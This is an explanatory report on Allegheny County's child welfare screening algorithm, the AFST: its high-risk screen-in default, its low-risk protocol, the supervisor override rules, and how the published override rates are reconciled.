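# Mandatory screen-in cutoffs and supervisor approval for overriding high child welfare risk scores

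## How a report of neglect is screened and where the risk score comes in

A child protection hotline takes reports of suspected child abuse and neglect from the public and from professionals such as teachers and doctors. Hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" a report, or referral, which means opening an investigation, or to "screen out" the referral, which means closing it without one. Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people, have made this decision with the help of a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). The model gives a referral a score from 1 to 20. If the score passes a cutoff and the referral includes a young enough child, staff must open an investigation unless a supervisor overrides the requirement. The county first called this rule "mandatory screen-in" and now calls it the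 high-risk protocol.

Other places have since adopted similar tools. An April 2024 review of the research by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which runs the AFST, lists Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties among the users.

### Neglect, abuse and the choice to investigate

Before the county decides anything, Pennsylvania sorts each referral into one of two legal classes. A Child Protective Services (CPS) referral alleges abuse as state law defines it, or severe neglect. County staff have no choice about these: an investigation must begin within 24 hours. A General Protective Services (GPS) referral alleges something less clear-cut that may still put a child at risk. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) gives neglect, truancy and a parent's substance use as examples. Rittenhouse,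 Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, examined 79,725 GPS referrals from 2010 to 2019. About 29 percent alleged inadequate physical care and about 22 percent a caregiver's substance abuse. (The second and third of these authors also built the AFST under contract to the county.)

The county can screen out only General Protective Services (GPS) referrals, so a risk score can change the decision only for those. The software also scores Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals, but the score doesn't affect how they are handled. Most referrals are GPS. They made up 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals the hotline received in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

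The two classes also have different consequences. A GPS investigation cannot put anyone on ChildLine, the state's registry, but it can lead the county to open a case on the family and sometimes lead a court to take a child away.

### From the call to the decision

Suppose a teacher reports that two brothers keep arriving at school hungry and in dirty clothes. The teacher may call the county directly or call the state hotline, whose staff forward the allegation by email. Either way, the report reaches a call screener, the worker who takes in the referral.

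The screener first works out what the caller knows and who is involved: the boys, any other children in the home, the parents, the person allegedly responsible and other adults at the address. Next the screener looks these people up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public services. A search may turn up earlier referrals, time in foster care, a parent's jail booking or a history of mental health or drug treatment. Even if these records have no bearing on whether the boys had breakfast, the screener may learn a good deal about the household from them.

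The screener then rates the risk to the children and their current safety before running the AFST. The Irish Examiner's *Can an algorithm tell when kids are in danger?*, a reprint of a January 2018 New York Times article, describes one such call, in which the screener ran the tool as the last step. After a few seconds, a colored bar appeared on the screen, green at 1 and red at 20, and the family of a three-year-old scored 19. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes.

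The referral then goes to a supervisor with the screener's recommendation. Sources agree that the screener does not decide alone, but they differ slightly on how the two share the work. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says in its FAQ that supervisors alone make the screening decision, after weighing the caller's account, the score and the screener's view. The department's main technical volume, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), refers to the "joint discretion" of screener and supervisor. Rittenhouse and colleagues give more weight to the screener, whose recommendation the supervisor "reviewed and approved."

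In a minority of cases, a worker does a "field screen," visiting the child before anyone decides whether to investigate. The county used to require one before screening out any GPS referral with a child aged 6 or younger in the household. When it introduced the AFST, it lowered that age to 3 and added other triggers, such as a fourth referral in two years with no investigation so far. The AFST and the new field screen rules began at about the same time, which complicates any comparison of the years before and after.

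### What an investigation means for a family

If the supervisor screens the referral out, the county may tell the family about other services, but it takes no further action unless someone calls again.

If the supervisor screens the referral in, it goes to an investigator, usually in one of the county's regional offices. The investigator visits the home, talks to people who know the children, such as teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. State law allows 60 days from receipt of the report for the investigation. During that time or afterwards, the investigator and their own supervisor decide whether to open a case. If they do, a social worker may monitor the family, or the family may receive services, either voluntarily or under compulsion.

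The most serious outcome is home removal, in which a judge orders a child into foster care. The parents, the children and the county each have a lawyer in court. Removal can happen at any point, even during the investigation. Of the GPS referrals that staff screened in under the first version of the AFST, between August 2016 and November 2018, about 39 percent led to an open case and about 9 percent to the removal of at least one child within 90 days. So most investigated families had an investigator visit their home and question their children's teachers, then heard no more from the county. It is hard to tell from administrative records whether the investigation helped or harmed them.

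### What the AFST predicts

For each child on a referral, the AFST estimates the probability that a court will remove that child from home within two years if the county investigates. It does not estimate whether the current allegation is true. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years." The model was trained on removals, which the county uses as a proxy for harm.

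The first version also had a second model, which predicted whether a child would be referred again after a screen-out. The developers dropped it in late 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that a high score on that model could simply reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling the hotline. Black children are also most over-represented at the referral stage, so a model of future referrals tended to over-represent them too.

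The second version uses records of child welfare involvement, jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health, and adds birth records. It no longer uses public benefits data, because the current data had stopped matching the data the developers used to build the model. It also adds the nature of the allegation, which screening staff had requested. Race is not an input, though the county acknowledges that some inputs, such as criminal justice history, correlate with it.

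To build this version, Vaithianathan and colleagues took referrals from April 2010 to July 2014 and followed what happened to each child. They made one record for each child in each referral, which gave 82,211 records. They trained and tested the model on the 45,801 records in which staff had screened the child in, because the aim was to predict removal after an investigation. They used LASSO, a form of regression that discards variables that add little, to narrow 451 candidate variables to 126. The tool now scores every type of referral, including types that staff used to close, but the model had less training data for those.

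The developers measured accuracy by how often the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to a randomly chosen child who was not. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The second version was right 76 percent of the time, which is useful but far from certain. Its accuracy was slightly lower for Black children (74 percent) than for others (77 percent).

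To convert predicted probabilities into scores, the developers ranked the children's records by risk and divided them into 20 equal bands, so a child with a score of 20 is in the riskiest 5 percent. Because the score is a rank, a 20 does not mean that removal is likely. In the county's original analysis, the first version of the tool put about a quarter of records in its "mandatory screen-in" class. Courts removed 22 percent of the children in that class within two years, compared with 2 percent in the lowest class.

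Staff see one score per referral, the highest among the children. If the two hungry brothers score 12 and 16, the screener sees 16, and a household with more children has more chances of a high score. For referrals under the high-risk protocol, the screen shows a notice instead of the number. Some referrals get no score because the county has only basic details, such as age and address, for the people on them. In April 2017, about one in ten referrals had no score for this reason.

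Investigators and the caseworkers who take over once a case is open never see the score. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might look harder for danger and find more of it, and the score would then help cause the removal it predicted. Screeners learned about this risk in training and were told not to share scores with investigators. In 2019 the county said it would explore letting some investigation managers see the score, but its April 2024 review states that neither investigators nor caseworkers ever do.

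### Screening before August 2016

Most of this process predates the AFST. Screeners could already search the Data Warehouse, and the county expected them to, but they had no guidance on how much weight to give any record, and the county could not check whether they had looked. A screener might give a father's recent arrest a lot of weight in one referral and miss a similar arrest in the next. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who interviewed staff, report that screeners and supervisors relied mainly on the child's age and the allegation. Staff almost never learned what happened to the family afterwards, so they had little chance to improve their decisions.

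Between April 2010 and May 2016, staff screened in 48 percent of GPS referrals. When the developers ran their model over past referrals, they found that these decisions followed predicted risk only loosely. Staff had screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases and screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk ones, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an older web page from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The county has repeated this result ever since.

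The second figure holds up better than the first. The county's technical volume also shows staff screening out a quarter of the highest-risk referrals, but it shows them screening in only 24 percent of the lowest-risk ones, half the first figure. The two analyses probably defined the "lowest-risk" group differently. Because "highest-risk" means highest according to the model, the finding directly measures how often staff and the model disagreed. Calling those disagreements mistakes requires further evidence. The county has a little, since only 1 percent of the lowest-risk referrals that staff investigated led to a home removal within two years.

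Before August 2016, a screener gathered the records and made a recommendation on every GPS referral, whatever the family's history, and a supervisor reviewed and approved it. Screeners still need a supervisor's agreement to close a neglect referral. Any claim that the high-risk protocol moved discretion from screeners to supervisors has to account for this earlier approval requirement, though a rule might change how closely supervisors review recommendations.

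### Unneeded investigations and missed dangers

A screening decision can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is an investigation that a family did not need, which brings intrusion and stigma. A false negative is a screen-out that leaves a child in danger. Investigating more families reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and investigating fewer does the opposite, so staff need better information to reduce both.

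These errors are hard to count because nobody observes harm directly. Deaths and near-deaths are unambiguous but too rare to model. Between April 2010 and February 2015, the county found 21 children who died or nearly died more than 50 days after an earlier call, and staff had screened out that call for 10 of them. Researchers therefore use removal from the home as a proxy for harm. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a false negative when staff screen out a referral and a court removes one of the children within six months, and a false positive when staff screen in a referral and no removal follows in that time.

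Both counts are flawed. If an investigation gets a struggling mother into drug treatment and her children stay at home as a result, it is recorded as a false positive. A child who is screened out and later suffers is not counted at all if nobody calls again. Courts also make mistakes, and a wrongful removal after a screen-out would look like a danger the hotline had missed. Rittenhouse and colleagues concede this last point but argue that the AFST is unlikely to have changed how often courts err, so comparisons over time are still meaningful. They use investigations that substantiate no allegation as a second measure of false positives. This is a reasonable check, but according to the county's 2017 methodology report, which two of them helped write, substantiation does not have a very meaningful definition in GPS cases.

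The risk score itself may have the same weakness. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that a model of removals may predict how the child protection system responds to a family rather than how much danger a child is in. To test this, they compared scores with hospital records. The odds of a later hospital visit for injury were 1.7 times as high for children on high-risk referrals as for others, which suggests that the score reflects some real risk of harm. They also checked visits for cancer, which abuse does not cause, and found no clear link among children overall. Among non-Black children, however, the odds of a cancer visit were also 1.7 times as high, a statistically significant difference. At least for these children, the score may partly reflect poor health or frequent hospital use as well as danger at home.

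## What the written rules say about the cutoff, the default and the sign-off

The wording of the high-risk rule has changed several times since 2016, and the county's own documents sometimes contradict one another about it.

### The first cutoff

The first version of the tool gave each child two scores, one from each of its models, but only the home-removal score could make screen-in mandatory, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2017 methodology report. If the highest removal score among the children passed a threshold, call screeners would have to accept the referral for investigation unless a supervisor overrode the requirement. The report's section on the rule doesn't specify the threshold, but the department's April 2024 review lists it as 18 or higher.

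The screen showed the higher of the two scores, which could confuse screeners. If a child scored 12 for removal and 20 for another referral, the screener would see a 20, the highest possible score, even though the rule did not apply. A separate alert reading "Mandatory-screen in" marked the referrals the rule covered.

About 24 percent of past referrals fell in this mandatory class, although only 15 percent of children's records score 18 to 20. This is probably because one high-scoring child puts the whole household in the class.

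The developers called any threshold for acting on risk "admittedly normative and context-specific", meaning that data alone cannot set it. They aimed to capture as many as possible of the children who died or nearly died from abuse, because the county's leadership gave these cases the highest priority. They found 123 such cases among past referrals. Sixty (49 percent) fell into the mandatory class, which held a quarter of all referrals, and 37 fell into the "high" class just below it. Extending the rule to the "high" class would have captured 79 percent of the cases but required the county to investigate about half of all referrals. A version of the model that included race captured the same 49 percent, which was one reason the developers recommended leaving race out.

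This check is weaker than it looks because the 123 cases include children who were hurt before the referral or at the same time. A near-death creates child welfare records that could raise the family's score the next time someone calls. Only 18 incidents came more than 50 days after the referral, late enough for an investigation to have had a chance of preventing them. The developers acknowledged this, used the cases as markers of high-risk families, and did not claim that the rule would have saved these children.

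They also compared scores with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Physical assault led to a hospital visit for 3.14 percent of children whose highest removal score was 20, against 0.18 percent of those who scored 1, a 17-fold difference. The difference was 21-fold for self-inflicted injuries but only 1.4-fold for accidental falls, roughly as one would hope if the score tracks violence and distress more than ordinary accidents. As with the deaths, some of these visits came before the referral.

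The hospital figures are a good reason to pay more attention to higher scores, but they don't show that the cutoff should be 18. Among children treated for assault, the highest score in the two years before the visit averaged about 15, so many would have fallen below the cutoff.

The developers compared the model with several simpler rules, and the model did better than all of them. One rule flagged any referral on which some child or adult had at least two other referrals in the past year. It flagged 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of those led to a removal within two years. Among the same number of referrals ranked highest by the model, 27 percent led to a removal within two years.

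Staff already investigated three quarters of the highest-risk referrals before they had the tool. Following the rule every time would therefore have changed the decision on only about 6 percent of GPS referrals, or about 700 a year at 2017 volumes.

By early 2017 the developers wanted a better trigger, so they tested a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The riskiest 25 percent by that method included 77 percent of the children whom courts later removed, compared with 58 percent for the model in use. The developers recommended adding it as a second flag, but when the county replaced the model the following year, it chose LASSO, which it considered easier to run and check. By then, Vaithianathan and colleagues had also found that their early tests overstated accuracy, because siblings could appear in both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it.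 This overlap may have inflated the random forest's results too.

### From "mandatory" to a protocol

The original rule lasted about two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (updated August 2018) still describes "mandatory screen-ins" and mentions no age condition or rule for low scores. A footnote explains that the county puts "mandatory" in quotation marks because supervisors may override the screen-in.

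The county introduced the second version of the tool at the end of November 2018, or in December according to its 2019 package of reports. This version dropped the model that predicted future referrals, so the trigger and the displayed number came from the same prediction. At the same time, the county gave the rule its present name, age condition and on-screen notice. It also added a low-risk protocol, under which the default is to screen out.

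| Period | Default is to screen in | Default is to screen out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal score of 18 or higher; no published age condition | No such rule |
| November 2018 to October 2019 | Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | Score under 11, with every child 12 or older |
| From October 2019 (latest published text: April 2024) | Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | Score of 1 to 12, with every child 7 or older |

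The high-risk trigger has barely changed since 2018, while the low-risk one has widened considerably. At first, the low-risk protocol covered only 4 percent of referrals, compared with 24 percent for the high-risk protocol. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, date the low-risk change to October 26, 2019. Rittenhouse and colleagues give the original low-risk cutoff as a score under 11 in their main text but under 10 in a footnote.

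In its 2019 FAQ, the county calls both protocols "nudges," a term from behavioral economics for arrangements that steer a choice without removing any option. It says it chose nudges because it worried about giving the score too much power. It also says the nudges had brought staff decisions only slightly closer to the model, and that it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. Five years later, the high-risk protocol was still a default that supervisors could override, so any stronger approach the county may have tried did not last.

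### Three referrals under the 2024 rule

The high-risk protocol applies to a referral about a nine-year-old with a score of 19. The screener sees the notice but not the score, so they can't tell whether the child scored 18 or 20. The software has already set the decision to screen in.

Suppose the score is again 19 but the only child is 17. Nobody on the referral is under 16, so the high-risk protocol doesn't apply, and the score is far too high for the low-risk one. The screener sees the 19, close to the red end of the bar, and staff decide without a default. The model gives both families the same score, but the county treats them differently. Oddly, staff get more exact information about the family for which they have more discretion. If the 17-year-old had a ten-year-old sister in the home, the high-risk protocol would apply, even if nobody had alleged that she was a victim.

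The third family has children aged 8 and 12 and a score of 10. Both children are over 6 and the score is below 13, so the referral is low-risk and the software sets the default decision to screen out. Before October 2019, the eight-year-old would have kept the family outside the low-risk protocol, and the screener would have seen the score with no default. Under the 2024 rule, a five-year-old brother would also keep the family outside the protocol.

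Sources differ on whether the high-risk protocol covers a referral whose youngest child is exactly 16. Vaithianathan and colleagues say it covers a child "age 16 years or younger," but in the same table they reproduce the on-screen notice, which reads "Children Under Age 16." Rittenhouse and colleagues write "aged 16 or under." The county writes "younger than 16" in both its 2019 FAQ and its April 2024 review. Under 16 is the safer reading because the county uses it and staff see it on the screen, but only the software's code could settle the question.

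None of these documents gives a reason for the age condition, but the 2019 FAQ offers a clue. The county writes there that many high-scoring referrals concern older children whose situations "do not feel like abuse/neglect" to screening staff. An age limit would remove the oldest of these children from the protocol.

### What a screen-out requires

Suppose the screener on the nine-year-old's referral thinks the allegation is too weak to investigate. The screener cannot avoid the protocol by skipping the AFST, because staff must run it before anyone can finalize a decision. The screener can recommend a screen-out, but the decision is already to screen in, and the recommendation alone does not change it.

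The supervisor must then approve the screen-out by overriding the default and giving a written justification. If the allegation also affected a child aged 3 or younger, the county's field screen rules would require someone to visit before the supervisor could close the referral. Finally, the county reviews the override, according to the 2018 and 2019 FAQs.

The FAQs and methodology reports don't explain who does this review, what counts as a good enough reason or what happens if the reviewer disagrees. They also don't require a second signature from anyone above the supervisor. The written rules require little paperwork, though staff may see it differently.

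Supervisors already reviewed every recommendation, so the protocol changes only their starting point. A supervisor who agrees with a screener's recommendation to close a referral could otherwise simply approve it, but under the protocol, agreeing takes more work than disagreeing.

The 2017 wording moves some authority from call screeners to supervisors, because the rule binds screeners and lets only supervisors override it. How much authority screeners lost depends on whether they had shared in the ordinary GPS decision, as the methodology report describes, or only advised on it, as the FAQs describe. If they had only advised, they lost no decision-making power, but the rule still made their recommendations to close high-scoring referrals less likely to succeed.

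### Why the low-risk default is easier to override

Rittenhouse and colleagues report that staff need explicit supervisor approval to screen out a high-risk referral but not to screen in a low-risk one. Consistent with this, Vaithianathan and colleagues mention override documentation only for the high-risk protocol, and they write that screening out "is recommended" for low-risk referrals.

The county's own accounts do not make the difference clear. In the 2019 FAQ, the county writes that staff have to override the low-risk default to investigate, and in the April 2024 review it describes supervisors overriding both defaults. A supervisor makes or approves every screening decision, so screeners are unlikely to send low-risk families to investigators without a supervisor looking at the referral. The difference probably lies in the extra approval and the written reasons.

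The county seems more worried about missing a danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily. A supervisor who closes a high-risk referral has to explain why in writing, but nobody has to write an explanation before investigating a low-risk family. Other choices fit this interpretation. The developers set the original cutoff with deaths and near-deaths in mind. The county introduced the high-risk rule more than two years before the low-risk one, and it initially excluded every family with a child under 12 from the low-risk protocol.

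Even if the county thought a mistaken screen-out no worse than an unneeded investigation, it might also ask for more care before screening out because that step is harder to correct. An investigator who finds nothing wrong can close the case, whereas a screen-out usually ends the county's involvement until someone calls again. The 2019 expansion of the low-risk protocol suggests that the county was taking unneeded investigations more seriously than before, and in the April 2024 review the county names reducing them as one of the tool's main objectives. The two protocols still make it harder to screen out a high-risk referral than to investigate a low-risk one.

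### Mandate, default or recommendation

At different times the county has described the high-risk rule as a mandate, as a default and as mere information for staff. A mandate leaves hotline staff no choice, as with CPS referrals, while a default stands unless someone changes it and a recommendation has no effect until someone adopts it.

The strongest wording, that allegations at the highest scores "must be investigated," is on an older county web page. The 2017 methodology report is nearly as strong in places, and some of its tables list the mandatory class as "Auto." But according to the same report, the county told staff in training that the tool did not mandate any response and that they could screen out referrals with high scores. Staff evidently believed this, since under the first version of the tool they screened out more than a third of "mandatory" referrals, too many for "mandate"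 to be the right word for the rule.

"Default" is a better word for this setting than "recommendation", which is too weak, because the referral goes to an investigator unless a supervisor changes the setting and gives a written reason. The county uses "default" in its April 2024 review, and *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) describes children as "defaulted" into an investigation. The software only fills in an answer on a form that a person then submits, though the word could suggest that it opens investigations by itself.

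The rule is closer to a mandate for a call screener acting alone, because only a supervisor can override it. Under the low-risk protocol, the software also fills in an answer, but if staff can change it without extra approval, that answer is little more than a recommendation.

### The 2017 ethical review

Before launch, the county asked two scholars to review the tool's ethics: Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, who studies child and family welfare at the University of California, Berkeley. The county calls them independent, but its methodology report lists both as members of the consortium that won the contract to build the tool.

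Dare and Gambrill's *Ethical Analysis* (2017) found the AFST ethically appropriate, subject to several recommendations on matters such as training and monitoring. Their main argument was that staff would make these decisions, and some mistakes, with or without the tool, so the county should use the method that produces the fewest mistakes. They also saw "significant ethical issues" in not using the most accurate measure.

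They had less to say about staff discretion. They accepted that any threshold would misclassify some families, and they advised the county to limit the damage by letting experienced professionals judge how to respond to a high-risk family. But they placed much of that judgment after the screening decision. They noted that the county might respond to high scores with mandated home visits, which they thought "would provide just this sort of opportunity" for professional judgment. On this view, professionals still use their judgment in a compulsory investigation, because they visit the family. The review does not discuss the supervisor's power to override.

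This argument works only if an investigation is a fairly harmless way to find out more. Dare and Gambrill asked the county to keep its interventions supportive and as unintrusive as possible. But an investigation can end in the removal of a child, and parents know that when an investigator visits. Although the visit gives a professional room for judgment, it is also part of the burden that a wrongly high score places on a family.

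In its published response, the county described broader discretion than the reviewers did. It wrote that, under its official policy, the score was "only an additional piece of information" and should never override workers' clinical judgment about whether to investigate. This appears to conflict with the county's methodology report, published in the same volume, which requires call screeners to accept referrals above the threshold. The two statements are compatible only if "workers" means supervisors.

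The reviewers also cited some evidence in favor of compulsory steps. The developers had found that screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children when a field screen was required, and more inclined to screen them in when it was not. The county acknowledged this finding in the same paragraph of its response that described its new field screen rules. Those rules gave staff more discretion over visits, one of the county's older safeguards, while the county was limiting discretion over families with high scores.

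### Whether the rule still applies, and whether anyone else has one

The high-risk protocol was in force in April 2024, the date of the county's most recent detailed published description. Its status in late 2026 is uncertain. The department's current web page describes the AFST in the present tense, so the tool itself appears to be in use. The page does not mention a cutoff or either protocol, and it emphasizes that the tool is there to "support, not replace, professional judgment."

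That omission is poor evidence that the county has dropped the rule, because it used similar language in years when the rule certainly applied. The county has also not publicly announced a repeal. The protocol has probably survived in some form, but the county changed its details at least twice between 2018 and 2019 and may have done so again.

There is no documented case of another agency that opens investigations by default above a risk score. Some other agency may have a similar rule in an internal manual, since hotlines do not always publish their screening procedures. The county's April 2024 review does not describe any default in Los Angeles County or the three Colorado counties with similar tools. In Larimer County, one of the three in Colorado, researchers ran a randomized trial that gave some workers access to a score. Rittenhouse and colleagues contrast that kind of purely informational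 score with Allegheny's default. They also report that Oregon stopped using its algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, both after concerns about racial equity.

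## How often high scores are overridden, from county records

In April 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that supervisors override the protocols' defaults "regularly," but it gave no rate. In published figures for earlier years, the share of high-risk referrals that staff did not investigate ranges from 18 to 39 percent. Much of that variation is probably due to differences in how analysts counted.

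### The published counts

Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the tool, reported the earliest figure in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (2018). In logs from the first year, they found that supervisors overrode nearly one in four mandatory screen-ins and that the rate varied by supervisor. They plotted decisions by score for 11,157 referrals but did not say how many were mandatory screen-ins. Screen-outs fell sharply at a score of 18, where the rule began to apply, so staff were taking the rule into account.

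The county's own figure implies more overrides. A footnote in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a 61 percent "concurrence rate" for referrals marked for automatic screen-in between December 1, 2016 and November 29, 2018, so staff did not screen in the other 39 percent. The footnote does not give the number of referrals.

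Two university teams later analyzed the county's data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covered August 2016 to December 2017. It excluded referrals without a score, referrals that the law requires the county to investigate, and referrals attached to an open investigation, which left 11,802. Staff screened in 66 percent of the cases displayed to them as mandatory and screened out the other 34 percent. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covered August 2016 to May 2018 and counted each child on each referral separately. It found that supervisors had screened out 21 percent of the children labeled mandatory.

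The only later rate comes from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who studied the year beginning in late October 2019. They grouped referrals made within 14 days of one another into a single "episode" and counted each child in it. Staff screened out 928 of the 5,113 children under the high-risk protocol, or 18 percent.

| Source | Period | What the analysts counted | Share not screened in |
|---|---|---|---|
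| Chouldechova and colleagues | First year from August 2016 | Mandatory screen-ins that supervisors overrode | Nearly 25% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016 to December 2017 | Cases shown as mandatory, without open investigations | 34% |
| Cheng and colleagues | August 2016 to May 2018 | Children labeled mandatory, without active cases | 21% |
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | December 2016 to November 2018 | Referrals marked for automatic screen-in | 39% |
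| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | October 2019 to October 2020 | Children under the high-risk protocol, including active families | 18% |

### Why the early counts disagree

Both the one-in-four and the 39 percent figures come from the first version of the tool, so a change of version cannot explain the gap. The different dates do not fully explain it either. If supervisors overrode a quarter of mandatory screen-ins until the summer of 2017, they would have had to override nearly half after that for the two-year average to reach 39 percent. Cheng and colleagues, whose data run to May 2018, found no such increase.

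More likely, the analysts defined overrides differently. Chouldechova and colleagues counted families who were "already active" with the agency, and decisions still pending, separately from screen-outs. The county may have counted every referral that wasn't screened in as a failure to concur. Until September 2017, according to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, staff typically screened out new referrals about active families, presumably because a worker was already in contact with them. These families made up about 13 percent of children on GPS referrals before the tool was introduced and 15 percent in 2019–20. Adding 15 percent to the roughly 24 percent that supervisors overrode gives about 39 percent.

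The match may be a coincidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed open investigations and still found that staff had not screened in 34 percent.

Part of the remaining difference comes from a software fault that displayed some wrong scores until late 2017. The 34 percent is based on the labels staff saw. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and found that 29 percent of the cases that should have been labeled mandatory were not screened in.

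Cheng and colleagues also used corrected scores and treated any child without a screen-out label as screened in, so a pending decision counted as an investigation. That choice, the longer period and the count by child could together explain the drop from 29 to 21 percent, but nobody has published an analysis reconciling the two figures.

The documents do not show which early figure is right. Supervisors probably closed between a fifth and a third of the high-risk referrals where they had a real choice. The county's 39 percent figure is best read as an upper limit until the county explains what the figure includes.

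### The lower rate in 2019 and 2020

Part of the fall to 18 percent comes from changes in the rules rather than from staff coming to trust the score. In July 2019 the county began opening full investigations of new referrals about active families, unless the allegation essentially repeated one it had already processed. These screen-ins count as agreement with the default even though supervisors had little choice about them.

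If active families made up 15 percent of the high-risk group, as they did of all children on GPS referrals, and staff screened in all of them, the 928 screen-outs would be 21 percent of the remaining children. If active families made up a quarter of the group, which is plausible because families with open cases have more child welfare history, the rate would be 24 percent, about what Chouldechova and colleagues found in the first year.

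The age condition added in the second version of the tool also excluded some of the referrals about older teenagers that staff had been reluctant to investigate. That would lower the override rate even if staff judged referrals the same way as before.

Timing may have mattered too. In the spring and summer of 2019, the call screening unit tried to process more referrals on the day they arrived, partly to have scores ready for referrals that staff would otherwise probably have screened out before seeing one. Some earlier overrides may therefore have been decisions that staff had effectively made before the score appeared.

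Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince write that staff "frequently" override both protocols. The year they studied was unusual because the pandemic reduced the number of referrals from March 2020.

### One in four before the tool, one in four after

Supervisors overrode one in four mandatory screen-ins in the first year, and by the county's figures, the same share of highest-risk referrals was screened out before the tool. The two groups are not comparable, so the match does not show that the rule was useless.

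The county's historical figure draws on referrals going back to 2010. When the county repeated the figure in 2024, it did not state the years covered or the score that counted as highest-risk. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse. Referrals rose, and the share that staff screened in began to fall. A baseline that includes the years before this change therefore understates how many high-risk families staff were screening out just before the county introduced the tool.

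Two analyses of referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 give much higher figures. De-Arteaga and colleagues applied the first model to those months and found that staff had screened in 58 percent of the cases that would have been mandatory screen-ins and screened out the other 42 percent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince applied the second model and found that staff had screened out 49 percent of the 6,904 children in the high-risk group. That figure includes active families, whose referrals staff usually closed at the time. It fell to 44 percent after they adjusted for this and for other differences between the periods.

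If staff were screening out 42 percent of the high-risk group, as the newer baseline indicates, and that group made up about a quarter of referrals, perfect compliance with the rule would have changed about 10 percent of GPS decisions. The older baseline implies 6 percent.

### Why an override rate does not count changed decisions

An override rate doesn't show what staff would have done without the rule. Suppose two hotlines each flag 100 referrals. Staff at Hotline A would have investigated 80 without the rule and still investigate 80 with it, so their override rate is 20 percent and the rule has added no investigations. Staff at Hotline B would have investigated 40 and now investigate 60, so the rule has added 20 investigations even though their override rate is 40 percent.

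Allegheny's figures have the same problem. Under the first version, staff screened in 71 percent of the cases that should have been mandatory screen-ins, compared with 58 percent of such cases before the rule existed. Other changes made at the same time may account for some of that increase of 13 percentage points.

The net figure can combine changes in both directions. For example, staff might have opened 20 investigations they would once have declined and declined 7 they would once have opened. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45 percent, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the agency investigating as many families as its resources allow. If they are right, investigating more high-scoring families meant investigating fewer of the others.

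### Heavy caseloads

If resources limit how many referrals staff can screen in, staff should close more referrals when the agency is busy. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload on the Screening*, an undated draft anonymized for peer review, tests this with 64,870 referrals from January 2017 to November 2022. The researchers do not name the county, but they describe Allegheny's tool and protocols and cite its documents.

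The researchers report that final decisions departed from the score 36 percent of the time. They counted a departure whenever staff closed a referral that scored 15 or higher or investigated one that scored below 15. This is not an override rate, because the protocol's cutoff is 18. The figure includes closing a referral that scores 16, which overrides no default, and investigating a family that scores 13.

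The figure shows how loosely decisions followed the score. The median score was 15 and staff screened in about 48 percent of referrals, so decisions unrelated to the score would have departed from it about half the time.

The researchers then ran regressions on 40,647 referrals, controlling for the score, the allegation, the screener, the time of year and other factors. For every 100 additional open cases in the county, the odds of a screen-in were about 24 percent lower, which would reduce an even chance of investigation to about 43 percent. For every 100 additional open investigations, the odds were only about 4 percent lower.

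According to the researchers, staff turned away more high-scoring referrals when caseloads were heavy and accepted more low-scoring ones when caseloads were light. Their printed tables do not separate high scores from low ones, so the evidence for a general drop in screen-ins is stronger than the evidence for this difference by score.

They also claim that deviations follow a U-shape and are most common when the workload is very light or very heavy, but their coefficients only weakly support this. If *x* is the number of open cases in tens, the caseload part of the equation is −0.128*x* + 0.0003*x*². This is lowest at *x* = 0.128 ÷ (2 × 0.0003) ≈ 213.3, or about 2,133 cases, and the busiest day in the data had 2,129. Taken at face value, the curve falls across the whole observed range.

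Rounding makes the answer less certain, because the printed 0.0003 could stand for anything from 0.00025 to 0.00035, which puts the turning point between about 1,820 and 2,570 cases. The average day had 1,898 cases, so the U-shape would be real if the turning point were at the bottom of that range, but there would be little or no upturn over most of the rest. The summary table also has at least one misprint, since it lists a median caseload of 1,028, which is below the listed minimum of 1,637.

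A curve that only falls would still make sense. Busy staff investigate fewer families, which brings their decisions closer to the score when the families they drop have low scores and further from it when those families have high scores. The first effect may be larger.

The regressions also confirm that active families can greatly distort these rates. With the score and other factors held constant, the odds of a screen-in were more than 11 times as high for active families as for others.

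### What high and low rates can mean

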